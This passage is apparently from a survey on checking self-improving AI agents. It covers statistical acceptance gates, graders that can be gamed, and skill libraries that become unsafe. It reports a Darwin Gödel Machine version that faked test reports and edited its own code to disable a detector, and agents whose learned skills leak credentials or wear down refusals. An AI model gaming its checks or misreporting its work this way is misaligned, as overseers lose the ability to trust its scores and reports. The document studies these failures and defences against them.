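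The levels also shrink as the run goes on. At the 5% level, the simulation's test had a 29% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.10 with at most 512 observations. By the tenth attempt, the level was so small that this chance was below 5%, and even the best possible test would have had less than a 15% chance. If the evidence for each attempt stays this limited, the system will eventually stop accepting changes. Resetting the budget would let it learn again, but the original guarantee for the whole run would no longer hold.

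### Certificates that allow an early decision

A fixed test of 760 tasks is wasteful if 50 are enough to decide. But if the tester repeats an ordinary test after every few tasks and stops at the first favourable result, the chance of error rises above the stated level, because each repeat could give a favourable result by luck. An *anytime-valid certificate* is a record of evidence that remains valid however often the tester checks it and whenever they stop.

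ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, builds one by treating the test as a series of bets. It starts with a notional wealth of $E=1$ and runs both versions on the same tasks. It ignores tasks on which they agree. On each of the others, it bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its wealth that the candidate will be the one that succeeds:

$$E\leftarrow E\times\begin{cases}1+\lambda & \text{if only the candidate succeeds}\\ 1-\lambda & \text{if only the incumbent succeeds}\end{cases}$$

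If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.05$, the gate commits the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. With $\lambda=0.5$, this takes eight repairs in a row, since $1.5^8\approx 25.6$, or ten repairs if there is one regression along the way. An ordinary 5% test needs only five repairs without a regression, but it requires fixing the number of tasks beforehand.

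ZayxShawn tested PACE by planting a harmful instruction in the agent's prompt, so that removing it was a known improvement. The "accept if better" rule committed three or more edits per run on average, and 30% to 42% of them were false. PACE committed only the removal of the instruction and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. A fixed-size paired test matched PACE's accuracy, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence rather than early stopping. With a milder planted instruction, PACE accepted no false edits but gained 14 points of accuracy, compared with 18 for "accept if better".

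PACE's 5% limit on false acceptance applies to each candidate. Over 50 useless candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance could still reach $1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%$ if the tests were independent. PACE did much better than this in the experiments, but ZayxShawn proves no limit for a whole run, and the proof doesn't cover an agent that adapts its proposals to a reused set of tasks. The Statistical Gödel Machine provides a limit for the whole run by using $1/\alpha_k$ as the threshold for the $k$th candidate. The threshold for the tenth candidate is 2,200, which would take 19 repairs in a row to reach with the same bet.

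### The Two-Gate rule

The tests so far measure whether a candidate improves the overall result. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets separate requirements for the tasks an agent fails and those it already solves. A harness is everything around the fixed language model, including its prompts, code, tools and skills.

Let $Z$ be the agent's current failure rate. Let $L$ be the candidate's gain on tasks the agent now fails, counted as a share of all tasks, and let $D$ be the average size of the change on tasks it now solves. If $D$ is at most $\delta$, where $\delta$ now stands for the largest change allowed on solved tasks, then

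$$\text{overall gain}\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\,\delta$$

In the expense script example, the agent failed five of ten exports, so $Z=0.5$. The script repaired four of the ten, which makes $L=0.4$, and broke two of the five that the agent had solved, which makes $D=0.4$. The worst-case gain is $0.4-0.5\times 0.4=0.2$, the same net effect as before.

The rule uses estimates of these quantities, written with hats, and allows for an error $\varepsilon$ in each. It accepts a candidate only if

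$$\hat L\ge\tau,\qquad \hat D\le\delta,\qquad \tau-\varepsilon_L-(1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D)>0$$

The candidate must repair at least a share $\tau$ of all tasks and must not change the solved ones by more than $\delta$. The last condition requires a positive gain even if every error goes against the candidate. With $\delta=0.1$, the original expense script fails because it changes too much. The revised script, with four repairs and no regressions, stays within the limit. But ten files are again too few, because Hoeffding's inequality gives an error margin of about 0.43 for an average of ten yes-or-no results, which is more than the whole gain of 0.4.

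If the error margins hold with probability $1-\beta$, the chance of adopting a candidate with less than the calculated gain is at most $\beta$. The chances of error add up over the run, as they do in the Statistical Gödel Machine, and so do the guaranteed gains. This holds only if the validation tasks are a fair sample of what users will ask, the reward stays the same, and the system collects new reference data after each adoption.

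The rule can also block improvements to an agent that is already good. If an agent solves 92% of its tasks and $\delta=0.1$, a perfect candidate could gain at most 8 points on the failures, but the rule counts a possible loss of 9.2 points on the solved tasks against it, so no candidate can pass. Cai and colleagues offer an alternative that uses the candidate's own measured losses instead of the largest allowed change. This raises the score above which no candidate can pass, but the number of evaluations needed in the worst case still grows at least in proportion to $1/u$, where $u$ is the remaining gap to a perfect score.

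They tested a validation rule based on these two requirements on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks. An agent proposed 288 changes to its harness, and the rule accepted two. Further runs on separate tasks suggested that about a third of the proposals met the targets, although that estimate is very uncertain. One rejected proposal had an estimated gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks in the original validation, but the lower confidence limit was only 3.8 points, below the required 5. The later runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks. The 48 validation tasks in each setting provided too little evidence for the rule to identify a useful change.

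### A valid test of the wrong thing

All these guarantees apply only to the score the tester chose, so they wouldn't reveal an expense script that leaks bank details. Wu and colleagues say that an error budget can't fix a misspecified objective. Most guarantees also apply to averages, so protecting one small office would require enough of its files for a separate test.

Later tasks may also differ from the test tasks. The company could open an office in Seoul or change its accounting software, and the old files would be a poor sample of the new work. Cai and colleagues show how to deduct such changes from the guaranteed gain, but their method requires a limit on how much the tasks have changed.

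An agent can change the tasks it receives. If its cleaning skill works well, offices may stop tidying their exports before sending them, so the agent will start to receive messier files. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, studies agents that influence the data and tests used to judge them. He notes that when a theorem's assumptions are broken, its conclusion may still be true, but the proof no longer applies. His proposed gate lowers the estimated gain to allow for the change in tasks that an edit may cause. This correction requires knowing how much the agent affects the tasks, and Sengupta doesn't claim to have proved the whole system safe. He also left this gate out of his live software-engineering experiments because it took too long to run.

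### When the agent can become too many things

A test result is less informative if the agent could have found a skill to fit almost any result. Suppose the only possible rules for reading dates are "day first everywhere" and "month first everywhere". One unambiguous file is enough to choose between them, and if one of them is true, the chosen rule will also work for the next office. Now suppose the agent may keep a table with a separate entry for each office. The table can fit any combination of past results perfectly, but that fit is no evidence about an office that isn't in it.

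The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility as the largest number of cases for which a family of rules can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The two date rules have a VC dimension of 1. A table with one entry per office has a VC dimension equal to the number of offices, and a table that can keep growing has an unlimited VC dimension.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, apply this measure to the family of everything an agent could become through the changes its own rules allow. They prove that a finite number of examples can guarantee near-best performance for every distribution of tasks if and only if this family has a limited VC dimension. An agent may therefore accept a long series of changes that each improve its results on the available evidence, and still reach a point where no amount of data gives this guarantee.

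Their remedy is also called a Two-Gate rule, but it differs from that of Cai and colleagues. One requirement is that the candidate belong to a family with a VC dimension of at most $K$, which the developers fix before seeing the validation results. The other is that it reduce the validation error by more than $2\varepsilon_V$, where

$$\varepsilon_V\propto\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta_V)}{n}}$$

for $n$ validation tasks and a chance $\delta_V$ that the bound fails. Here $K$ does the job that $\ln M$ did in the earlier calculation for 50 candidates. The bound covers the whole family at once, so the system can reuse one validation set for any number of changes. If the developers adjust the cap or the thresholds after seeing the validation results, they need a fresh set or a method designed for reuse.

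Capping each skill separately isn't enough. A table with one entry is simple, but the family of all tables the agent could build by adding entries may be unlimited. The same applies to a library whose skills call one another. According to Wang and colleagues, finding a computable measure of flexibility that remains valid when components are combined is an open problem, so nobody can yet determine $K$ directly for an agent that writes its own programs.

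The theorem is also about the worst case. Large neural networks often generalise much better than VC bounds predict, and an agent that loses the guarantee may still do well on ordinary tasks. But the result is a reason to distrust a date script that gains another exception after every failed test, even if each exception raised its score. The cap works only if the agent can't loosen it.

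## When the learner can influence its own check

The guarantees in the previous section assume that a score keeps measuring the same thing while the agent learns. But an agent that learns from a score will try whatever raises it, including things other than doing the task well.

Suppose the gate for `clean_expense_export` tests whether the finished file is free of subtotals, repeated lines and dates stored as text. A script that deletes every row would pass, because an empty spreadsheet has none of these. Adding a test that the remaining amounts add up to the right total would catch this script, but a different bad script might still pass every test.

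The value of a pass therefore depends on how the agent arrived at its candidate. Suppose a gate passes 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones when the agent writes them without reference to the gate. A pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by $0.95/0.05 = 19$. Now suppose the agent revises its drafts until they pass, and that for a share $h$ of the wrong drafts that would have failed, it finds a version that passes but is still wrong. The multiplier becomes

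$$\frac{0.95}{0.05+0.95h}$$

With $h=0.5$ it is about 1.8. If $h=1$, every wrong draft eventually passes, so a pass is no evidence that the skill works. The gate's tests are the same for every value of $h$.

### Overfitting, exploiting and editing

An agent can overfit a fixed test, for example by saving a table of date rules for only the offices in the test set. The grader would still grade every file correctly, but testing on new files from other offices would reveal the overfitting.

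Testing on fresh files doesn't help if the agent has found a flaw in the grader. The script that deletes every row would pass the grader's check with an export from any office. Someone has to look at the outputs, see that they are useless and improve the grader.

A better grader doesn't help if the agent can edit the checking procedure, which includes the grader's code, the answer key, the log of what happened and the program that reports the verdict. An agent that can write to any of these could change its score without changing its work, so the company has to remove that access. The agent may also influence the check indirectly. If the accountants prepare next year's answer key from files the agent has cleaned, its date errors may be recorded as correct answers.

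A learner can exploit its own check without intending to cheat, because a system that tries many variations and keeps the highest scorers will keep one that scores well for the wrong reason as readily as one that works.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's false solution

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It tests each new version on programming tasks, rather than requiring a proof that the change is beneficial, as the original Gödel machine does. It archives the versions that work, and later versions can branch from any of them. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

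In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the agent. The underlying model sometimes produced reports of running a set of tests and passing them all when it had run nothing. This fault alone is a good reason not to let a gate rely on an agent's own report of its tests. The researchers wrote a function to detect such false reports, hid it from the agent during self-modification, and scored each version from 0 to 2 on three tasks.

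Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by partly correcting the fault. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had changed its own program, against its instructions, in a way that disabled the detector. A gate based only on the score would have ranked this version above the one that had made real progress.

The researchers had hidden the criterion, but the detector relied on records that the agent's own program produced, so the agent could alter the evidence without seeing the test. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking and report that it happened more often when they did not hide the detector. They give no rates, so it isn't clear how much hiding helped, but it did not prevent the hacking here. They suggest exploring systems with a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

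### Hyperagents: changing how the agent improves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure generates the instructions for each self-modification. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does tasks and another modifies the whole program, including itself. It can therefore change both how it does tasks and how it looks for improvements.

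Some of these changes were useful beyond the tasks that produced them. The researchers took hyperagents that had learned to predict whether conferences would accept papers and to design rewards for training a simulated robot, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for Olympiad mathematics solutions. The grader's accuracy rose from 0 to 63%. Transferring only the part that makes modifications produced a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 points for the task-solving part alone. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the required answer format, since the original task-solving part scored zero because it didn't follow that format.

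The hyperagents could not edit the scoring. At one point, a program for predicting conference decisions predicted acceptance for 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The hyperagent had written its own monitor for lopsided predictions, and after the hyperagent corrected the imbalance, accuracy rose to 63%. This internal check helped, but comparison with the conferences' real decisions showed that the first version was poor and the second better. If the hyperagent had been able to redefine accuracy, it might have had no reason to make the correction.

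The main experiments also used a fixed rule for choosing which version to modify next. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite that rule, starting from random choice. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for a rule written by people. With five runs of each, none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore did not show that letting the agent control selection helps, and it did not test control over scoring.

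A fixed check may also limit how far an agent can improve. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues think the fixed tasks and scoring may be partly responsible. They propose letting the tasks and evaluators develop along with the agent. That could allow further progress, but it would make it harder to tell whether a higher score meant better work. They warn that even with fixed scoring, hiding the final test tasks does not stop an agent from gaming the score it trains on.

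### Separating the proposer from the judge

Several systems let an agent change a great deal but keep part of the evaluation separate from it. They differ in what they separate, and their papers contain little direct evidence that the separation itself helps.

In Skill∞, the agent can rewrite its instructions for diagnosing failures, reviewing candidates and choosing among them. It rewrote them to require the stricter standard of evidence described earlier. Across the 83 tasks, it then selected 54% of the revisions that tied with their predecessors, down from 83%.

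Tao and colleagues keep scoring out of the agent's reach and conclude that gains can't come from tampering with the reward. They assert this from the design and do not test it, for example by comparing it with a version that gives the agent more access. The starting instructions also tell the agent to read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks, so it could still overfit them or exploit a flaw in a grader. The agent may also rewrite the package that contains the review criteria. A reviewer has to confirm that a new version preserves core duties, including review, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that no tool forces the agent to follow its procedure.

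*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents. One performs tasks, one evaluates the results, one (the optimiser) proposes changes, and one decides whether to accept them. The system also gives the first agent the correct answers so that it can produce example solutions, which the optimiser compares with failed attempts. This helps the optimiser locate mistakes, but the optimiser may also copy answers into the agent's instructions.

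To catch leaked answers, a language model rates each edited file from 0 to 1 for how directly it contains failed questions and their answers, and the gate rejects any file that scores above 0.8. The gate also rejects any file with more than five new worked examples. A change that passes both checks must then do at least as well as the current version on the latest batch of tasks and lose no more than 2.5 percentage points on either of the two previous batches.

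Jiang and colleagues tested part of this design by removing the check for leaked answers and excess examples. Accuracy on a set of telecoms questions fell from 86.9% to 80.1%, which suggests that the check was useful, although the comparison used only one model and one private dataset. They did not test the gate's isolation, because no version let the optimiser judge its own changes. The isolation is also incomplete, because when the gate rejects a change, it sends the optimiser a reason and allows up to three revisions, so the optimiser can learn what the gate accepts.

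In Google's developer guidance, *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, Melnyk and Dai (2026) write that whatever proposes a fix never grades it. A separate Google service does the scoring. In their example, a travel-planning agent sometimes ignored a change the user made partway through a conversation. A coding agent proposed a way to measure this and used a simulator to generate 25 conversations. The share of ignored changes fell from 21% (four cases) to 5%.

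This is a single example with no comparison against self-grading, so here too the benefit of separation is claimed but not tested. The separation is also less complete than the principle suggests, because the coding agent wrote the marking criteria and commissioned the test cases, even though it did not mark the conversations. If the agent had overlooked an important kind of change, the separate service could have applied the criteria perfectly and still missed failures involving it. A developer approves the plan and might notice the omission. Melnyk and Dai also caution that the graders are models and do not supply ground truth.

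The closest evidence on separating the learner from its check is the Darwin Gödel Machine team's remark that hiding the detector reduced objective hacking. Tang and colleagues' earlier comparison of executable graders with a language-model judge varied the kind of judge, not the optimiser's influence over it. A direct test would run the same optimiser twice with the same judge, let the optimiser influence the judge in only one run, and compare the resulting skills on tasks hidden from both runs.

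### An argument from logic

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff develop a more abstract argument that no reasoning system can fully verify its own reliability. The argument concerns agents that act only on proofs.

Let $T$ be a consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ can prove $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states that

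$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\quad\text{then } T\vdash\varphi$$

To prove its own general soundness, $T$ would have to prove $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$. If $T$ proved this for the false statement $0=1$, then by the theorem it would also prove $0=1$ and be inconsistent. So a consistent $T$ cannot prove its own general soundness.

An agent that takes an action only if $T$ proves it acceptable may want to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses $T$. To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to get from "$T$ proves that $b$ is acceptable" to "$b$ is acceptable" for any action $b$ the successor might take, including ones the agent can't yet foresee. Löb's theorem blocks this step unless $T$ can already prove that the particular action is acceptable. The agent could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker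 system that $T$ can prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

One reply is that the successor could supply a proof with each action for the agent to check, so the agent wouldn't need to trust its successor in general. This works only while the original agent is there to check the proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also explored formal constructions that avoid the steady loss of strength, though they did not regard the problem as fully solved.

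Another reply is to give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in a precise sense, comes to trust its own future probabilities. Its guarantees are about long-run behaviour, so they don't certify any particular decision.

The theorem also applies to an outside validator. A stronger system might prove $T$ sound, but it could not prove its own soundness, and a second agent that also used $T$ would have the same limit as the first. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to prefer external validation.

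Löb's theorem settles even less about agents that learn skills by trial. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests, and none of the skill-learning systems discussed so far requires an agent to prove that its reasoning is sound. The theorem doesn't prevent the company from checking whether the expense script handles a Chicago file by comparing the output with the correct dates.

### Does every validator need another validator?

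If a skill needs a check before it is kept, that check may seem to need its own check, and so on without end. *Hyperagents* describes a similar regress for improvement, in which adding a system to improve the improver only moves the problem up a level. It solves this by putting the levels into one editable program, but that won't work for validation because an agent that can edit its own standard can meet it by lowering it.

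The regress can instead stop at evidence that the learner cannot alter. Suppose a bank statement shows that an employee in Chicago paid for a taxi on 4 March. If the script dates the payment 3 April, the script is wrong, whatever the agent or the grader reports. The bank may occasionally make mistakes, but they don't depend on what would raise the agent's score, so further optimisation won't make them favour the agent unless it can choose which statements the grader sees.

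Checks at a higher level can also be less frequent. If an accountant verifies an answer key once and the agent can't change it, the gate can use it for many candidate skills until the accounting rules change, without her inspecting each decision. She may still make errors, and a second accountant could look for them, but the company can stop adding reviews when another would cost more than the errors it is likely to find.

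Evidence beyond the learner's control can still be incomplete. A bank statement can confirm the date of a card payment, but it won't show a cash fare or that the script sent staff details to an outside server. The hyperagents that predicted conference decisions could not change the historical record, but that record showed only what reviewers had decided, not how good the papers were. An agent that predicted every decision correctly would also reproduce the reviewers' biases.

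## Skills that work and are still unsafe

Suppose the finance agent has written two versions of `clean_expense_export` that produce identical, correct spreadsheets. One works out each office's date format from the file itself. The other uses the online converter mentioned earlier and sends it staff names and bank details on every run.

### Equal scores, different side effects

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, prove that no gate can separate such candidates by their scores alone. Let $r(u)$ be everything the gate reads about a candidate $u$, such as its test results and running time, and let $g$ be the rule that turns this into a decision. Then for any other candidate $v$,

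$$r(u)=r(v)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(r(u))=g(r(v))$$

The proof is that a rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. This holds for every $g$, so raising the pass mark won't help, and neither will testing a hundred more exports if both scripts clean them equally well. The gate needs a different kind of evidence, such as a log of the addresses the script sends data to.

Duan and colleagues ran every program in a limited set for each of six toy worlds. In one world, an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Four programs each earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two scored 50 on a hidden safety measure and the other two scored 0. Such mismatches occurred in four of the six worlds.

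They found the same problem in short notes that a customer-service agent could save and reuse. In 168 pairs, the two notes earned the same task score, but in 28 of those pairs they got different results on a fixed check for forbidden actions. Equal scores therefore usually went with equal safety results, but there was no way to identify the 28 exceptions from the scores.

According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a successful update has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse". Usefulness and safety don't have to conflict, but a system that selects only for usefulness has no basis for choosing the safer of two equally useful skills.

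### Misevolution in models, memories, tools and workflows

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe their paper, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, as the first systematic study of this problem. They call it *misevolution* when an agent's self-improvement goes wrong in unintended and sometimes harmful ways. They looked for it in four things an agent can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow.

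The tool experiment is the closest to skill learning. An agent might write a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder, find that it works, and save it. Later a user asks the agent to unpack another archive, in which an attacker has given one file a path outside the folder, so unpacking it could overwrite a system file. A tool that doesn't check paths would pass any number of tests on ordinary archives. Across eight models and 25 such pairs of tasks, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

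Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. None of the six models refused more than 7.3% of the 371 samples.

Memory could weaken an agent's caution even when the remembered work was harmless. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of learning strategies from ordinary software repairs. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply.

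Changes to the workflow had a similar effect. One system rearranged its steps to score better on programming problems, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

Models that trained on data they had generated also became less safe, even when the data contained nothing harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on its own data.

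The evidence on memory and tools comes from small, staged tests. In the main comparison, which covered customer service, sales, medicine and finance, the researchers wrote the agents' past experiences by hand. Gemini-2.5-Pro and a human judge assessed those cases, but Gemini-2.5-Pro alone assessed the reuse of self-made tools.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool experiments with eleven newer models. This is not an independent replication, because the two teams share several members, the test cases follow the same design, and Gemini-2.5-Pro was again the judge, but it does show that the problem persists in newer models. With misleading memories of past success, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in the customer-service cases rose from 0% to 100%. Nine of the other models reached at least 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5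 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields.

A model that resisted one kind of misevolution could still be vulnerable to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases and accepted 86% of the malicious projects. Across all eleven models, the rate of unsafe reuse ranged from 24% to 56%. Reminding the models to treat downloaded code as potentially unsafe greatly reduced acceptance of malicious projects for some of them. Gemini-3-Pro's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 2.7%, but Kimi-K2's fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%.

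### A Git hook that leaks passwords

These experiments compare an agent's behaviour before and after learning, but they don't follow a saved skill through a long series of tasks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, do this, and they begin with an example from programming. A Git hook is a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically at certain moments, for instance when a programmer records a change. The leak develops in three steps:

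1. *Writing.* A user asks Claude Code to add a hook that sends the project's local environment files to a team address, and to save the hook as the standard convention. Such files often contain passwords and access keys. The learning method turns the trajectory into a skill for setting up hooks.
2. *Retrieval.* Many tasks later, in a new session, a user asks only for the standard Git hooks in a fresh copy of a project. The request matches the saved skill, and the agent loads it.
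3. *Execution.* The agent follows the skill and writes a hook that sends the new project's environment file to the outside address.

Without the saved skill, the agent handles the second request safely. With it, the agent still installs working hooks, so a test that checks whether the hooks run would pass.

Even if the first team had a good reason to share its files, nobody in the new session asked for this. Chen and colleagues make the general point that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the conditions that made it acceptable. Reading the date with the day first also became wrong when the conditions changed from London to Chicago, but that error showed in the output.

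The leak can be stopped at each step. A gate can keep the skill out of the library, the system can avoid retrieving it, or the agent can decline to follow it.

### What happened across 525 tasks

Mao and colleagues built a test environment called SkillMisevo-Gym to measure the three steps separately. Every task starts in a new container with a new conversation, and only the skill library carries over, so any lasting change in the agent's behaviour must come from the library.

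The tasks form a benchmark called SkillMisevo-Bench, which has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Each episode starts with three malicious tasks, followed by three related harmless tasks, and repeats this pattern twice more. The agent's learning method updates the library after every three tasks. The episode ends with a new session of three harmless tasks, in which the agent has the final library but learns nothing further. The benchmark has 225 malicious tasks, 225 harmless tasks during learning and 75 harmless tasks in the new sessions.

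The researchers tested four agent products (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw), all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. They tried each product with five learning methods, including EvoSkill and SkillOpt, and also tested Hermes Agent with its own method, for 21 combinations in total.

| Outcome | Combinations out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Wrote unsafe skills | 21 |
| Retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 |
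| Did harm in the new session | 15 |
| Completed more harmless tasks during learning than without learning | 15 |
| Completed more malicious tasks than without learning | 17 |

Learning often made an agent both more useful and more dangerous. In the new sessions, Codex with AutoSkill completed 85% of the harmless tasks and did harm in 29%. Of the 15 combinations of agent and learning method that did harm in these sessions, 12 also completed more of the tasks than the same agent without learning. Ranking the combinations by usefulness would therefore put some of the harmful ones near the top.

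These figures come from tests designed to elicit harm, so they don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary use. Nine of the 21 tasks in each episode were malicious. The researchers also used an automated attacker to find situations in which an unsafe experience would produce an unsafe skill or make a harmless task go wrong, and built the benchmark from three patterns that reliably had these effects. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

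The first few malicious tasks caused most of the increase in harm. In a smaller experiment with two combinations, harm in the new session rose from 16% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three, but only to 41.3% after nine. The 16% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% from the other comparison, so the pattern of the rise is better evidence than the exact percentages. Mixing harmless tasks into the same library updates made little difference, and the agent kept the unsafe step along with the useful ones.

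The definition of success probably explains part of the result. EvoSkill learns from failures, and in this set-up a malicious task counted as a failure if the agent did not achieve the harmful goal, so refusals were among the failures EvoSkill had to fix. On Hermes Agent, the share of malicious tasks completed rose from 43.6% without learning to 83.6% with EvoSkill, and EvoSkill had the highest share on all four products.

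SkillOpt's gate had the same flaw in this experiment. It counted a completed harmful request as a success, so it would have accepted an edit that made the agent better at malicious tasks. SkillOpt still did no harm in the new session on any of the four products, according to the main judge, but that result can't be credited to the gate.

Gemini-3-Flash judged whether an agent had done harm, and Kimi-K2 judged whether a skill was unsafe. Grok-4.5 repeated both sets of judgments and found harm in the new session for 14 combinations instead of 15. Three people labelled 450 trajectories and about 100 skills without seeing the models' verdicts. Pairs of people agreed on 93.8% of the trajectory labels. Gemini matched the majority label on 93.3% of trajectories and Grok on 93.6%, about as often as the people agreed with one another. Kimi matched the majority on 91% of the skills.

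### Cutting the unsafe step out of a skill

Rejecting the Git-hook skill outright would also discard its correct instructions for installing hooks. Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, which tries to remove only the dangerous part of a skill. A model called the critic reads each candidate skill and its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages. Another component, the deleter, can remove those passages or narrow an overly broad rule, but it can't add text. The deleter gets two attempts, and SafeEvolve uses the edited skill only if it still loads and the critic gives it a lower risk score.

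If neither attempt succeeds, SafeEvolve adds the original candidate to the library with the critic's report attached and relies on later protections. When the agent retrieves skills, SafeEvolve favours those with high estimated usefulness and low risk, and it retires those that prove too risky.

The researchers tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two learning methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill, and compared it with several alternatives. SecureClaw is a security add-on that applies fixed rules, and ClawKeeper combines safety instructions, plugins and a separate monitoring program. The "usefulness only" version has the same controls as SafeEvolve but receives no safety information. The figures below are for the new sessions, except in the last column, which divides harm by unsafe retrievals on the assumption that harm occurred only when the agent had retrieved an unsafe skill.

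| Protection | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm done | Harmless tasks completed | Harm per unsafe retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% | 60% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% | 26% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% | 19% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% | 29% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% | 46% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% | 47% |

SafeEvolve cut harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed 12.7 percentage points fewer harmless tasks in the new session. During learning, it completed almost as many as before (58.0%, down from 58.4%), so a company that monitored only that period would miss most of the drop. Much of the drop seems to come from retiring skills. With retirement switched off, the agent completed 60.7% of the new session's tasks, and harm rose only to 5.3%.

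To preserve more of the useful workflow, SafeEvolve-UP accepts an edited skill only if the skill still performs well enough on a small set of harmless tasks. This recovered nearly all of the lost usefulness but slightly increased harm.

SafeEvolve compares less favorably with SecureClaw. Each row averages two sets of 75 tasks, so the difference between 4.0% and 4.7% is one task in 150. SecureClaw's agent also completed 29 more harmless tasks. SafeEvolve left far fewer unsafe skills in use. SecureClaw's agent retrieved unsafe skills almost three times as often, but did harm less often when it had one. A skill that does no harm in three test tasks may still do some later, so SafeEvolve's lower retrieval rate has some value.

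The "usefulness only" version cut harm by more than half without any safety information, and its agent completed the most tasks. This result is harder to explain, but removing unhelpful material from a library may also remove some dangerous material. The agent still did twice as much harm as SafeEvolve's, so the result doesn't show that selecting for usefulness alone is safe.

Errors by the judge, Gemini, also make such small differences hard to interpret. The reported precision and recall imply that it raised 12 false alarms among about 270 harmless trajectories in the human-labelled sample, or 4.4%. At the same rate in the new sessions, false alarms could account for most of the harm Gemini still reported with SafeEvolve. They were probably rarer there, since Gemini found almost no harm in agents that had learned nothing. The large drop from 21.3% is still convincing, but the results don't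 reliably rank the best protections.

### Comparing a candidate with its double

A critic that sees only one skill has to decide how much risk is avoidable. Uploading a file might look like a necessary part of cleaning it until the critic sees another script that does the same job without uploading anything. DoppelVet, the gate that Duan and colleagues built, makes this comparison before a commit:

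1. The system records everything the existing gate reads about the candidate.
2. It searches for alternatives that produce exactly the same readings, and chooses the one whose visible behaviour differs most from the candidate's.
3. It runs both from the same starting state.
4. A model compares the two runs and rates the candidate's risk. It does this twice, with the runs in opposite orders, because a model's verdict can depend on which run it sees first.
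5. The system averages the ratings and applies fixed checks, then accepts the candidate, rejects it or abstains.

If the search finds no alternative that behaves differently, the system abstains and leaves the library unchanged. The search can also take a lot of computation. Testing 20 alternatives to the expense script on ten exports would take 200 runs for a single candidate.

Duan and colleagues measured how well models recognised harmful updates with and without the comparison. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful update as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across nine models, the comparison raised the average AUC from 0.762 to 0.940 in the toy worlds and from 0.681 to 0.826 in customer-service conversations. The strongest models had little to gain in the toy worlds, where Claude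 Opus 5 went from 0.994 to 0.996. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.752 to 0.940 in conversations, so comparison can still help a strong model when the behaviour is more complicated.

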